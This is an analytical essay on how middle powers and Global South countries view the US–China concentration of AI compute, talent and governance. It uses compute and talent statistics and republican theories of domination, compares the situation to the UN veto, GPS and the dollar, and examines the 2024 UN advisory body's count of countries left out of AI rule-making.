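# How middle powers and the Global South see a US–China AI duopoly

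## The US and Chinese share of AI, and the countries outside it

A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, make the most advanced artificial intelligence. These two countries also hold most of the specialised chips that run AI, and about three quarters of the researchers who publish at one of the field's top conferences work there. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) reports that people in nearly 150 countries use AI, on infrastructure that the US and China largely control.

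Many governments outside the pair regard this as a harm, as do UN bodies and many scholars. Some want a larger share of the benefits. Others fear that a foreign government could switch off a system they rely on, or object to having no part in the decisions. Vashistha (2026) writes in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the rest of the world has little say in building, testing or governing the technology.

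"US–China AI duopoly" is commonly used to mean that actors in the United States and China together hold most of the world's capacity to build and run the most advanced AI. Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, so the set changes every few months. Training and running these models takes compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them. Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip) that would do the same work.

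The leading American labs keep their strongest models on servers they control and sell access, which they can end. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, the numbers set during training, so anyone with enough compute can download and run the model without the developer's continuing permission.

### Middle powers and the Global South

In writing about AI, a middle power is a state with significant economic or diplomatic influence that cannot match the United States or China in AI on its own. Canada, France, Japan, India and Brazil are the standard examples. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* starts from the same premise and argues that middle powers can still keep some freedom of choice by working together.

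Because the definition of a middle power is relative to AI, it includes countries such as France, which has nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and would pass for a great power in most other contexts. The label also covers countries with very different amounts of leverage. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) separates middle powers that are deeply embedded in the AI supply chain from those that mostly feel AI's effects. The Netherlands is in the first group because a Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Unlike most middle powers, it therefore has a chokepoint, a step so few can perform that whoever controls it can cut others off.

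The Global South is the mostly lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. The label is political, and which countries it covers is disputed. Neither geography nor income settles the question. India is a leading member although it lies entirely north of the equator, while Australia is excluded. Singapore and Qatar are rich, but both belong to the Group of 77, the main caucus of developing countries at the UN. China is hard to classify because its diplomats describe it as part of the Global South, but the caucus names it separately, issuing statements as "the Group of 77 and China". China may therefore be backing a Global South complaint about the AI powers even though it is one of them.

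India and Brazil are both middle powers and part of the Global South, so they can speak as developing countries asking for a fairer share or as large economies with their own ambitions. India hosted the 2026 AI Impact Summit. It also supplies talent to the United States. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that 11% of the top researchers at US institutions in 2019 had earned their first degree in India. Few countries in the Global South have comparable bargaining power, so India's position is poor evidence about theirs.

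### Four things that can be concentrated

People who complain that AI is concentrated may be talking about capability, ownership, access or rule-making. Capability is having the chips, electricity and skilled people to build and run frontier models. Ownership is legal title to the chips and models. Access is the ability to use them, on whatever terms. Rule-making is the power to set those terms and the related laws and technical standards.

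A country can have one of these without the others. A hospital in Nairobi may have excellent access to a model that no Kenyan owns, could build or has any say over. Companies may also own parts of the AI supply chain that are located in other countries. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 137 elements and records which countries hold positions in it. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions, but only one of the recorded activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has one position through its own firms and four on its territory. A government can tax or regulate activity within its borders and put pressure on companies headquartered there, but Liu and Turobov point out that neither location nor headquarters by itself amounts to government control.

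Rule-making is harder to measure than capability, ownership or access. A UN advisory body tried to measure it in 2024 and found that 118 states were outside all seven of the governance initiatives it examined.

### Chips, electricity and people

The best current estimate of where AI compute is located comes from the research group Epoch AI, which uses customs records and figures for domestic chip production. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added between 2022 and mid-2026 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. The American share has been rising and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the Epoch data. China has 18% of the world's AI chips by number, according to the same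 report, but only 10% of the computing power because so many of its chips are weaker models.

China's total is the least certain of these figures. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total. These figures exclude compute that Chinese customers rent in other countries, which US export rules generally permit, so Chinese developers can probably use more than 10% of the world's compute. But even if China's share were double that, at 20%, the United States would still have more than three times as much.

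Germany, Japan and France used to be leaders in scientific supercomputing, but Epoch AI found that by May 2025 they played only marginal roles in the large chip clusters that AI needs. Dror Poleg, who charts Epoch AI's database of notable models, attributes almost all the estimated compute for training frontier models to the United States and China.

The distribution is less extreme when measured by electricity use. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) attributes 45% of the electricity used by the world's data centres in 2024 to the United States, 25% to China and 15% to Europe. These figures cover all data centres, including those that store photographs and process payments, so they are a loose guide to AI. China's share may also look larger in electricity than in compute because Huawei's chips need more power for the same work.

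More top AI researchers work in China than in the United States. Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, traced the researchers whose papers were accepted at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the most selective in the field. 凤凰网's Chinese report on the findings, *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), put their number at 10,280. Between 2022 and 2025 the share working in China rose from 27.1% to 40.6%, while the American share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. The two countries' combined share barely changed, from 73.5% to 74.8%, so the rest of the world stayed at about a quarter. Within that quarter, Asia gained and Europe lost ground. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, noted that ETH Zurich and Oxford had dropped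 out of the top group of employers.

China's rise owes more to researchers staying in the country than to researchers returning from abroad. Of the NeurIPS authors with a Chinese first degree, 69% now work in China, up from 57% in 2022. Sheehan and Zhuang checked on 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still there in 2025. Conference papers are an imperfect measure of strength at the frontier because the companies that build the best models publish little of their most valuable work, so counting papers may overstate China's strength.

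| Measure | United States | China | All others | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute added, 2022 to mid-2026, by location | 72% | 10% | 18% | Epoch AI |
| Electricity used by all data centres, 2024 | 45% | 25% | 30% | International Energy Agency |
| Authors at NeurIPS 2025, by place of work | 34% | 41% | 25% | The Information, from Carnegie |

### Is it a duopoly?

The US and China together hold most of the total on all three measures, so they fit the definition of a duopoly. Their shares of compute are not similar in size, though the word suggests they would be.

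One way to see how wrong is the Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to judge how concentrated a market is. Take each participant's percentage share *s*, square it, and add up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopolist scores 100² = 10,000. Two equal halves score 5,000, and a hundred participants with 1% each score 100.

In Epoch AI's split, the United States has 72% of compute and China has 10%, which add 72² = 5,184 and 10² = 100 to the index, for a total of 5,284. The other 18% would add at most 18² = 324, if one country held all of it, and only 54 if six countries held 3% each. The index for compute therefore lies between about 5,300 and 5,600.

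If the United States and China split their combined 82% evenly, at 41% each, their squared shares would add up to 3,362, and the remaining 18% could raise the total to at most 3,686. The real distribution scores roughly one and a half times as much. It also scores above the 5,000 that the two countries would reach if each held half of the world's chips.

China contributes only 100 of the more than 5,000 points in this sum. The same calculation for researchers gives about 2,800 to 3,500 points, and there the US and Chinese shares are comparable. The index was designed for companies in a market, so it is a rough tool for comparing countries, and it doesn't measure how anyone uses the chips. But by this measure, "duopoly" describes the research workforce much better than the hardware.

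Individual sites differ just as much. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that Horinger had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, which would still be about an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that China has three of the 60 largest.

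China is not about to close its AI compute gap with the US by making its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips.

### The smaller gap between models

Chinese models trail American ones by months, a smaller gap than the difference in compute would suggest. Ma and Yang describe a regular pattern in which an American lab releases a new frontier model and a Chinese open-weight model soon comes close to it. Chinese developers' researchers, their smuggled and rented chips, and distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, could help explain how they keep up with so much less hardware. It is hard to say how much each contributes.

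Chinese open-weight models have also spread beyond China. Sheehan and Zhuang found many American startups building on Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen because the models perform well for their cost. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese-made chips have begun to run popular models and are starting to be used for training. But Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

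For countries outside the pair, much depends on whether the compute gap or the model gap matters more. Winter-Levy and his co-authors call the distance between the best systems and the open or cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". While it stays small, a ministry in Brasília can download a Chinese model and run it on servers in Brazil without much concern for who owns Colossus 2, though it would still need chips, and more of them as it served more people. If the premium grows, because further progress demands enormous compute or because labs find a way to stop distillation, the ministry has to ask an American company for the best models, and access becomes lopsided, as hardware already is. On present evidence the premium is modest, but nobody knows whether it will stay that way.

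### Countries and companies

The US share of new compute, 72%, counts chips by where they are located. Measured by ownership, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. It also estimates that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American cloud firms. That is lower than China's 10% share by location because it measures who owns the chips, and because the two estimates cover different periods. If an American firm builds a data centre in Ireland, the chips count towards the 18% located outside the two powers, even though no Irish company owns them.

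The owners of AI chips are often not their users, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tracks the two separately. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. "Two powers" is therefore shorthand for a few dozen companies, the firms that rent them compute, and the two governments whose laws bind them. Those laws can matter more than who owns the chips. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its most advanced models, and later lifted the order.

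## Whether concentrated control is a harm in itself

When the United States lifted its June 2026 order, foreign customers could use Anthropic's models again, but Washington kept the power to issue another. Philosophers disagree about whether such a power wrongs the people subject to it even when it isn't used. If it doesn't, other countries would have no grounds to object to a duopoly that behaved well and shared its gains fairly.

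The usual complaints against the duopoly differ in what they count as the harm, and so in what would put it right.

An instrumental objection to concentrated control is about its consequences. Suppose American and Chinese labs, each afraid of losing to the other, skip safety tests, and a faulty model then brings down power grids in other countries. Better testing would answer this objection even if the distribution of chips did not change.

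A distributive objection concerns how the benefits of AI are shared. If a diagnostic system works well in English and Mandarin but badly in Hausa, patients in northern Nigeria benefit less from it than patients in Ohio. Money and better Hausa data would fix that without anyone having to give up control.

Only a domination objection, which is about power, makes concentrated control a harm in itself. Suppose a country's tax office runs on a foreign model, and the service is excellent and fairly priced. The foreign government can still switch the model off, and the tax office has nobody to appeal to.

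Governments tend to mix these complaints. Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible?* lists security, resilience, economic competitiveness, and cultural and linguistic inclusion among the things governments want from AI sovereignty. A generous supplier could help a country compete and provide a model that works well in Hausa, but it could not provide the part of resilience that comes from not needing that supplier.

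### The domination argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Whoever controls advanced AI can decide matters basic to other peoples' lives.
2. Those peoples can neither contest the decisions nor leave at tolerable cost.
3. Being subject to such power is a wrong, even when the holder uses it well.

How much power AI confers and how hard that power is to escape are factual questions whose answers could change within a few years. Philosophers have mostly argued over the moral claim that subjection is wrong in itself.

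*Digital Domination* (2025), a paper about the users of AI, uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit counts it as interference to remove an option, replace it with a different one (for instance by attaching a penalty), misrepresent it, or credibly threaten any of these. Whoever controls a model can do all of them. They can end access or raise the price and, unlike an electricity company, they can also use the product itself to mislead people, by changing what the model tells them about a medicine or an election.

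Pettit considers domination clearly objectionable only when it reaches people's basic liberties, the choices that matter for a flourishing life in their society. His examples include managing one's own affairs, associating with others and obtaining material resources. Foreign control of a photo-editing app wouldn't qualify, so the premise depends on how far AI has entered hospitals, courts and tax offices. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) argues that by the time officials notice their dependence on AI, it is usually already built into code, contracts and procurement systems. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, warns that leaders cannot opt out, and that governments slow to deploy AI will lose influence at home and abroad. Both papers are partly forecasts, and the institute advises governments to adopt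 technology. The premise is partly true today and will become truer if adoption continues.

García-Herrero and Dutta use the term "N−2 problem" for a world in which all but two states depend on the United States, China or both. They expect most countries to take part in the AI economy, but "on terms set unilaterally by one or both members of the duopoly". Dependent countries can neither contest these terms nor opt out. Kenyans, for example, have no vote in American elections, and their courts cannot bind the US Department of Commerce.

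The claim that nobody can leave is weaker. A country unhappy with its American supplier can turn to a Chinese one, which gives suppliers a reason to treat their customers well. Philosophers in the republican tradition would answer that a country is still dominated even if it can choose which supplier dominates it. Open-weight models are a more serious exception, though a country still needs chips to run them and has no guarantee of getting next year's version. The premise therefore holds for closed frontier models and for hardware, but only loosely for models already on a country's own servers.

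What counts as being able to contest a decision also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes two rival accounts of when power is arbitrary, meaning uncontrolled. On the procedural account, power is not arbitrary if it is reliably controlled by effective rules that everyone concerned knows. On the democratic account, the people subject to the power must control it themselves, directly or indirectly. Pettit illustrates the democratic account with Andrea, who gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return them without 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob has power over Andrea, but she controls it because he is following her instructions.

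The two accounts differ on whether the domination could be ended by a treaty guaranteeing every country access to frontier models, with a court to enforce it. Such a treaty could be enough by the procedural standard even if Washington and Beijing wrote all of it, but the other countries would need a share in writing it to meet the democratic standard.

Republican political theorists argue that unchecked power over others is wrong even when it is used well. Their standard example is a slave whose well-meaning master leaves him alone. They say he is unfree because the master may treat him however he likes, no matter how he actually treats him. If freedom were simply the absence of interference, this slave would be freer than the slaves of a cruel master, and he would become freer still as he learned to read his master's moods. Republicans find that absurd.

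The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which an imperial power governs a colony without consulting anyone there but mostly neglects it. The colony wins independence, and its new government passes more laws than the empire did. The non-interference view implies that independence made the people less free, which few would accept. Joseph Priestley made the same point about the lightly taxed American colonies in 1769, when he argued that if the people of England could compel the colonists to pay one penny, they could compel them to pay their last.

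Pettit extended the idea to relations between states in "A Republican Law of Peoples" (2010). As Gädeke (2016) reconstructs his position in *The Domination of States*, the international order should give each people a collective version of individual freedom, which means protecting its state from domination by other states, international organisations and powerful private bodies such as transnational corporations. Laborde and Ronzoni (2016), in *What Is a Free State?*, argue that globalisation creates new kinds of unchecked power over states, and that citizens of a dominated state are themselves exposed to domination. Their account includes power held by non-state actors, which fits AI well because a ministry's supplier is usually a company. *Taking back control* summarises their view as saying that free states need an order that protects them through counter-power, redistribution, democratisation,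 constitutional limits and regulation. It also criticises them for neglecting how early modern republicans thought about the international order.

In Gädeke's account, a dominated group has fewer choices. It also becomes uncertain and changes its plans to suit the powerful, as when a state gives up on free health care because it expects its creditors to object. And it loses standing, because others have little reason to listen to a party that cannot risk displeasing them. Power can have an effect without anyone interfering. For example, a government that depends on American cloud services might quietly drop a tax on American technology companies even though nobody in Washington asked it to.

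### A benevolent duopoly

Suppose the United States and China settle their differences, run advanced AI together and share every benefit with the rest of the world. A clinic in Malawi gets the same medical models on the same day as a hospital in Massachusetts, free and in Chichewa. The two powers never cut off anyone's access, spy on anyone or slant the models' answers. But no other country has any say in the arrangement, and none could build a replacement.

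The arrangement has no bad consequences, so it gives no instrumental grounds for objection. Malawi's share of the benefits is as large as anyone's, so it gives no distributive grounds either. Somebody might reply that control is itself a good and that two countries have all of it. That is a fair point, but the complaint is then about power rather than shares.

The domination objection still fully applies. Malawi has its medical models because two foreign governments want it to have them, and it will keep them only as long as they do.

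It is hard to know how far to trust this verdict. People told to imagine a power that nobody will ever abuse tend to go on imagining the abuse. If *p* is the probability that the holders misuse their power and *L* is the loss that would follow, the expected harm is

E = p × L

The thought experiment sets *p*, the probability of misuse, at zero, so anyone whose unease came from that risk should now feel none. Pettit thinks some unease would remain. He distinguishes concern about how likely misuse is, which varies with *p*, from concern about the power itself, which does not. Readers whose unease has gone probably had an instrumental objection all along.

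On this argument, control wrongs outsiders when they can neither check nor escape it. Two changes to the story help to show this. Suppose the two powers sign an enforceable treaty that gives every country a right to the models and a vote on any change to the terms. All the chips stay where they were, but most of the domination disappears. Or suppose they give Malawi the models' weights and a data centre in Lilongwe that it can maintain itself. Malawi then no longer needs anyone's permission, at least until those models fall too far behind. Figures showing that two countries hold most of the chips and researchers are evidence of such control, but they don't prove it.

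A wrong can also be real and still worth tolerating. A mother in Malawi whose child recovers thanks to the free model may find the loss of national standing acceptable. Republican theorists have not settled how to weigh freedom from arbitrary power against other goods. Someone who believes that having fewer AI developers makes a catastrophe less likely could accept the whole domination argument and still prefer the duopoly.

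### The veto, GPS and the dollar

Countries already live under concentrated control of several other things, and have responded in different ways.

Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block a substantive resolution. Other states have almost no way to contest this, since an amendment to the UN Charter needs ratification by all five. According to Amani Africa's *From Ezulwini to an Equitable World Order*, African states make up just over a quarter of the UN's members and feature in 70% of the Council's agenda, but none has a permanent seat. Still, the veto only lets a permanent member stop the Council from acting. It doesn't let France or Russia give Kenya orders, so in that respect it is weaker than control of a system that Kenya's hospitals run on.

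GPS comes closer to the benevolent duopoly. The US military runs the satellites and provides a free civilian signal to the whole world, though it deliberately made that signal less accurate until May 2000. Even so, Russia kept its own system, the European Union and China built global ones, and India and Japan built regional ones. Military planning explains much of that spending, because armed forces don't want to rely on a rival's satellites for navigation. But most EU members are American allies, and they still spent billions on their own system when they could already use GPS for free.

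Thanks to that spending, an ordinary phone now picks up several satellite navigation systems, so its owner would lose little by giving up GPS. GPS also gives its operator less selective control than AI does. The satellites broadcast in one direction to anyone with a receiver, so the United States can jam or degrade the signal across a region but can't deny it to a single hospital. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse any account, including a hospital's.

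Dollar payments leave outsiders much less freedom to act, even when they are rich American allies. Banks in most countries settle dollar transactions through the American banking system, and the US Treasury can shut them out of it. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for moving dollars on behalf of Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients. When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, France, Germany and the United Kingdom openly disagreed. The next year they set up a company called INSTEX to handle trade with Iran without dollars, but it completed only one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023.

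García-Herrero and Dutta argue that dependence on AI is worse than dependence on the dollar. AI reaches further into the daily work of government, they write, and countries have only a few years to build alternatives before suppliers and standards are locked in. They also think switching is harder, because a state can rewrite its trade contracts in another currency fairly cheaply but cannot quickly rebuild the models, cloud services and chips that its hospitals and courts rely on.

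INSTEX casts doubt on the point about switching. Avoiding the dollar was easy on paper, but European companies still stayed away from Iran because they feared losing the American market. Models are also often the easiest part of an AI system to replace. García-Herrero and Dutta are more convincing about cloud services and chips, where AI does look more like the dollar than like GPS.

### Objections to the argument

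Some critics object that unused power harms no one. Since William Paley in 1785, they have suspected that non-domination is only an obscure name for secure non-interference, and they ask what more you could want if a master is certain to leave you alone. Pettit answers that you could want not to have a master. That describes the republican intuition well, but it won't persuade anyone who doesn't share it.

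Niko Kolodny raises a different objection in his 2023 book *The Pecking Order*. Any group of people could in principle band together and interfere with you. If the mere possibility of interference amounts to domination, then countless groups dominate everyone at every moment, and no institution could ever free them. The complaint would apply to every possible world, so it couldn't be used to criticize a particular one.

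Pettit replies that an agent dominates you only if it already exists and knows it has the power to interfere with you. The mere possibility that such an agent will come to exist is not enough. An imaginary alliance of Brazil, Japan and France that might one day cut off Kenya's software therefore has no power over Kenya now. The US government, by contrast, already has the legal authority, the officials to use it and companies that obey it. In *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, Icardi (2025) draws on Gädeke's later work to argue similarly that the ability to interfere counts as domination only where it rests on a structural asymmetry of power. The gap in compute is a good candidate for such an asymmetry.

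This seems to deal with Kolodny's difficulty, but it also implies that, strictly speaking, the US–China duopoly dominates nobody. On Pettit's account, a group dominates someone only if its members know that the others will back them up, and the United States and China are rivals with no such understanding. Each has power over some countries, and a number of countries are exposed to both. The two powers acted as one in the thought experiment, but in reality a skilful government can sometimes play one off against the other.

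**States are not persons.** Kolodny thinks the deeper complaint is about inferiority, which can exist only between human beings. Ranking a person below a collective body would be, in his words, "a kind of category mistake". If he is right, Kenya cannot complain of being the United States' inferior, and neither can individual Kenyans. Pettit holds that collective bodies have wills and so can dominate people. But he is willing to assume that the domination *of* a collective matters only through its effect on its members, so he must explain how dominating a state affects its citizens.

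Gädeke supplies one by building on Pettit's work with Christian List on how groups reason. Suppose, for example, that a cabinet of three ministers has agreed to license a foreign model only if it is both safe and affordable.

| | Is it safe? | Is it affordable? | License it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minister B | Yes | No | No |
| Minister C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

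A cabinet may find that most of its ministers think an AI model is safe, most think it is affordable, and most oppose licensing it. If safety and affordability are enough to justify a licence, the cabinet must overrule one of these majorities to be consistent. Its decision therefore depends on its members' views but is more than a tally of them. A foreign power that can overturn that decision takes away a choice that no minister could have made alone. The people who lose this choice are individuals acting as members of the group, so Gädeke can treat the domination of a state as a distinct wrong without assuming that a nation is a being separate from its people.

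The case against domination is harder to apply to autocracies. Pettit holds that only states that represent their people have a claim to be free from outside domination. He writes that extending this claim to an oppressive state "would be madness", since it could license mass killing. He accepts that outside control of such a state may benefit its people, and Laborde and Ronzoni allow the same in exceptional circumstances.

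Gädeke disagrees, and imagines a dictatorship next to a far more powerful neighbour. Young guerrillas overthrow the dictator and try to set up a free state, but they can reform it only as far as the neighbour allows. The neighbour's power had therefore constrained the people even under the dictator, because it limited what they could make of their state if they ever took control of it. Gädeke adds that an outsider who decides alone that its control is good for the locals is already dominating them.

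The example shows that foreign control of an autocracy's AI can wrong the people who live there. The claim to independence belongs to them, even when their ruler invokes it to demand sovereign AI. The example doesn't show that they would be better off if he had his own frontier model, which he might use to watch them more closely.

Most Americans and Chinese do not control AI either. A few executives and officials make the important decisions, and a nurse in Ohio has little more influence over OpenAI's next model than a nurse in Nairobi. *Digital Domination* applies Pettit's definition of domination to individual AI users, so a person can object to being dominated by a company from their own country.

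The nurse in Ohio, unlike the nurse in Nairobi, can vote for the legislators who regulate the company and can sue it in her own courts. Chinese citizens have no competitive national elections, and many have little beyond what Gädeke calls the power to protest. So the objection extends the argument to more people instead of refuting it, but it weakens the case for one popular remedy, building a national AI champion. If Brazil builds one, Brazilians will exchange a foreign master for a domestic one, which is an improvement only if they can control it through elections and courts.

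### The insider test

Some governments that denounce concentrated power may only dislike being excluded from it. The test is whether they would still object if they held one of the leading positions themselves. Few states have had the chance to show this with AI, so the best evidence comes from other settings where outsiders have said what they would do with a seat, especially the long debate over the UN Security Council.

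In a 2016 decision, the African Union's Assembly said it was "opposed, in principle, to the veto", but that "so long as it exists, and as a matter of common justice", every permanent member of the UN Security Council should have one. African leaders demand two permanent seats with the veto and five non-permanent seats. The Namibian Broadcasting Corporation reports that the union's committee on the issue repeated the call for permanent representation at the 39th summit, in 2026. Others have proposed permanent African seats without a veto. Wilson Center's *Africa and the US “Non-Proposal” on UN Security Council Reform* argues that this would probably preserve an unequal order, because African members would lack the veto that other permanent members have.

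The African Union arguably passes half the test. Africa cannot abolish the veto without the consent of the five states that hold it, and it can consistently oppose a privilege while asking for equal treatment as long as that privilege lasts. But if its demand were met, more states would have vetoes, and every state without one would be exposed to all of them. No one knows whether two African governments would keep opposing the veto once they had it.

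Brazil, Germany, India and Japan campaign together as the G4 for permanent seats on the UN Security Council. In a statement recorded by the United Nations, the group told negotiators that new permanent members should have the same responsibilities and obligations as the present ones, but would not use the veto until the question was decided at a review after 15 years. The G4 described its position as aligned with the African Group's, and the two do agree on what new members should get. But the G4 appeals here to the principle of parity with the present members, whereas the African Union opposes the veto itself.

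Failing the test is a reason to doubt an objecting state's sincerity, because it suggests that the state is complaining about its own share of power and will stop once it joins the dominant powers. But this doesn't refute the domination argument. A slave who would gladly own slaves is still wronged by slavery, and his objections to it may be entirely correct.

Passing the test shows that the objector is sincere, but its objection could still be wrong. A country like Malawi can also easily claim to pass, because it gives up nothing by renouncing a leading place in AI that nobody has offered it.

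A state can also fail the test unfairly, because it can want its own AI without wanting to lead. Pettit has used "antipower" to mean the reciprocal power that people need over those who govern their lives. A country that builds enough AI to keep its hospitals running whatever Washington decides is seeking antipower, and no republican could object. It should fail the test only if it would also be willing to put its neighbours in the position it has just escaped, for example by selling them models on terms that only it could change.

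France is unusual in that it is outside the US–China AI duopoly but has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Since 2013 it has urged the permanent members to refrain from using their vetoes in cases of mass atrocity, and it supports adding permanent seats. It has not offered to give up its own veto. The restraint it proposes is voluntary, so countries without a veto would still depend on the goodwill of the five that have one.

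## Exclusion from rule-making: the UN report of 2024 and its results

Every UN member has a vote in the General Assembly, but governments have made many of their agreements on AI elsewhere, in smaller groups. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence examined seven of these agreements and found that 118 of the UN's 193 members had joined none of them. The report is also the fullest official statement of the complaint that most countries have no part in writing the rules.

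### The advisory body's argument

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up the body in October 2023. He chose its 39 members from 33 countries out of more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024). They served in a personal capacity, so the Chinese members did not speak for China. They published their report as a majority consensus that no member had to endorse in full. Some worked for the companies whose power they were criticising, including co-chair James Manyika of Google and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer.

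The members argued that AI crosses borders at every stage. Its minerals, training data and users come from all over the world, and its development, they wrote, "concentrates power and wealth on a global scale". National laws stop at the border, so a government acting alone can do little about a harmful system built abroad. The leading AI companies often have more direct influence over how people use AI than most governments do. The members concluded that some rules must be global and that people everywhere should help make them. They wrote that the concentration of decision-making in the AI industry "cannot be justified".

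The advisory body made distributive, instrumental and domination objections without separating them. It argued that a widening digital divide could limit AI's benefits to a few states, companies and individuals, which is a distributive objection. It also made the instrumental objection that rules covering only part of the world cannot prevent arms races or a race to the bottom on safety. The report comes closest to the domination objection in its conclusion, where the members wrote that if a few developers or the countries that host them govern AI, most people will live with its effects "without their having any say".

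The claim that is hardest to accept is that people affected by a technology deserve a say in it. Political theorists call this the all-affected principle, and it can give people a say in too many decisions. When the US Federal Reserve raises interest rates, Zambia's debts become harder to repay, but few people think Zambians should vote on American interest rates. The principle is more plausible if it covers only power over basic matters that people cannot escape, which is roughly the republican test for domination. The advisory body used the broad version, asking for more voices in governing a technology that "affects all of us".

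The report was aimed mainly at "a handful of private AI developers and deployers" and secondarily at the countries that host them. It therefore supports a general complaint about concentrated control, but it was not written against the United States and China as a pair.

The report also groups AI risks by whether they might harm individuals, politics and society, the economy, or the environment. "Power concentration" and "technological dependency" are the first two of the seven economic risks. The list therefore treats dependence as a risk in its own right, alongside the job losses or biased decisions it might lead to. But each entry is only a phrase, so readers cannot tell whether the body's members thought dependence was bad in itself or only feared its results. Listing it under the economy also makes it look narrower than it is, since courts and armies can depend on foreign AI too.

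### Counting who belongs

The seven initiatives that the advisory body examined were plurilateral, meaning that each involved a limited group of states rather than the whole UN. Two were sets of AI principles from 2019, one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and one from the G20, a group of large economies. The others were the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI treaty between 2022 and 2024, a 2022 declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024.

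The body counted a country as a party to an initiative if the country had endorsed the relevant text. Membership of the European Union or the African Union alone was not enough. The body left out regional agreements and agreements made within the UN, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI.

| Initiatives joined | Countries |
|---|---|
| All 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 |
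| 2 | 23 |
| 1 | 21 |
| None | 118 |

Multiplying the two numbers in each row and adding the results gives 211 memberships, out of a possible 1,351 (7 × 193). The seven countries at the top hold 49 of the 211, or 23%, though they are less than 4% of the UN's members.

All 29 countries in the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes the United States, Canada and Australia, had joined at least one initiative, as had 22 of the 23 in Eastern Europe. Most countries in the other three regional groups had joined none: 48 of 54 in Africa, 44 of 54 in Asia-Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean.

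The seven countries that had joined all seven initiatives were the G7 members: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. This was partly a result of how the body chose its sample, which included a statement issued by the G7, so no other country could have joined all seven. Without that statement, the two countries that had joined six would also have joined every initiative in the sample, bringing the total to nine. The number of countries that had joined none would still have been 118, because every G7 country had also joined other initiatives.

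The figure of 118 depends on leaving out the UN's own work. The General Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution on AI in March 2024, and if the count had included it, no country would have scored zero. The figure therefore shows exclusion from groups outside the UN, where the richer countries had been doing much of their work on AI.

China, which has the second-largest share of the world's AI compute, is not among the seven countries that belong to every initiative in the sample, although it belongs to the G20 and signed the Bletchley Declaration. Six of the seven are middle powers, including Italy, which has very little AI compute. The exclusion that the body measured therefore separates the G7 and its partners from most of the Global South. The 118 excluded countries would still be outside if American and Chinese companies lost their lead in AI.

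Membership also gives the six middle powers little control over the duopoly. Most of the seven initiatives are non-binding, and belonging to all of them didn't protect Canada or Japan in June 2026, when Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its best models. An African government that joined all seven would help write principles but would be just as exposed to a similar order.

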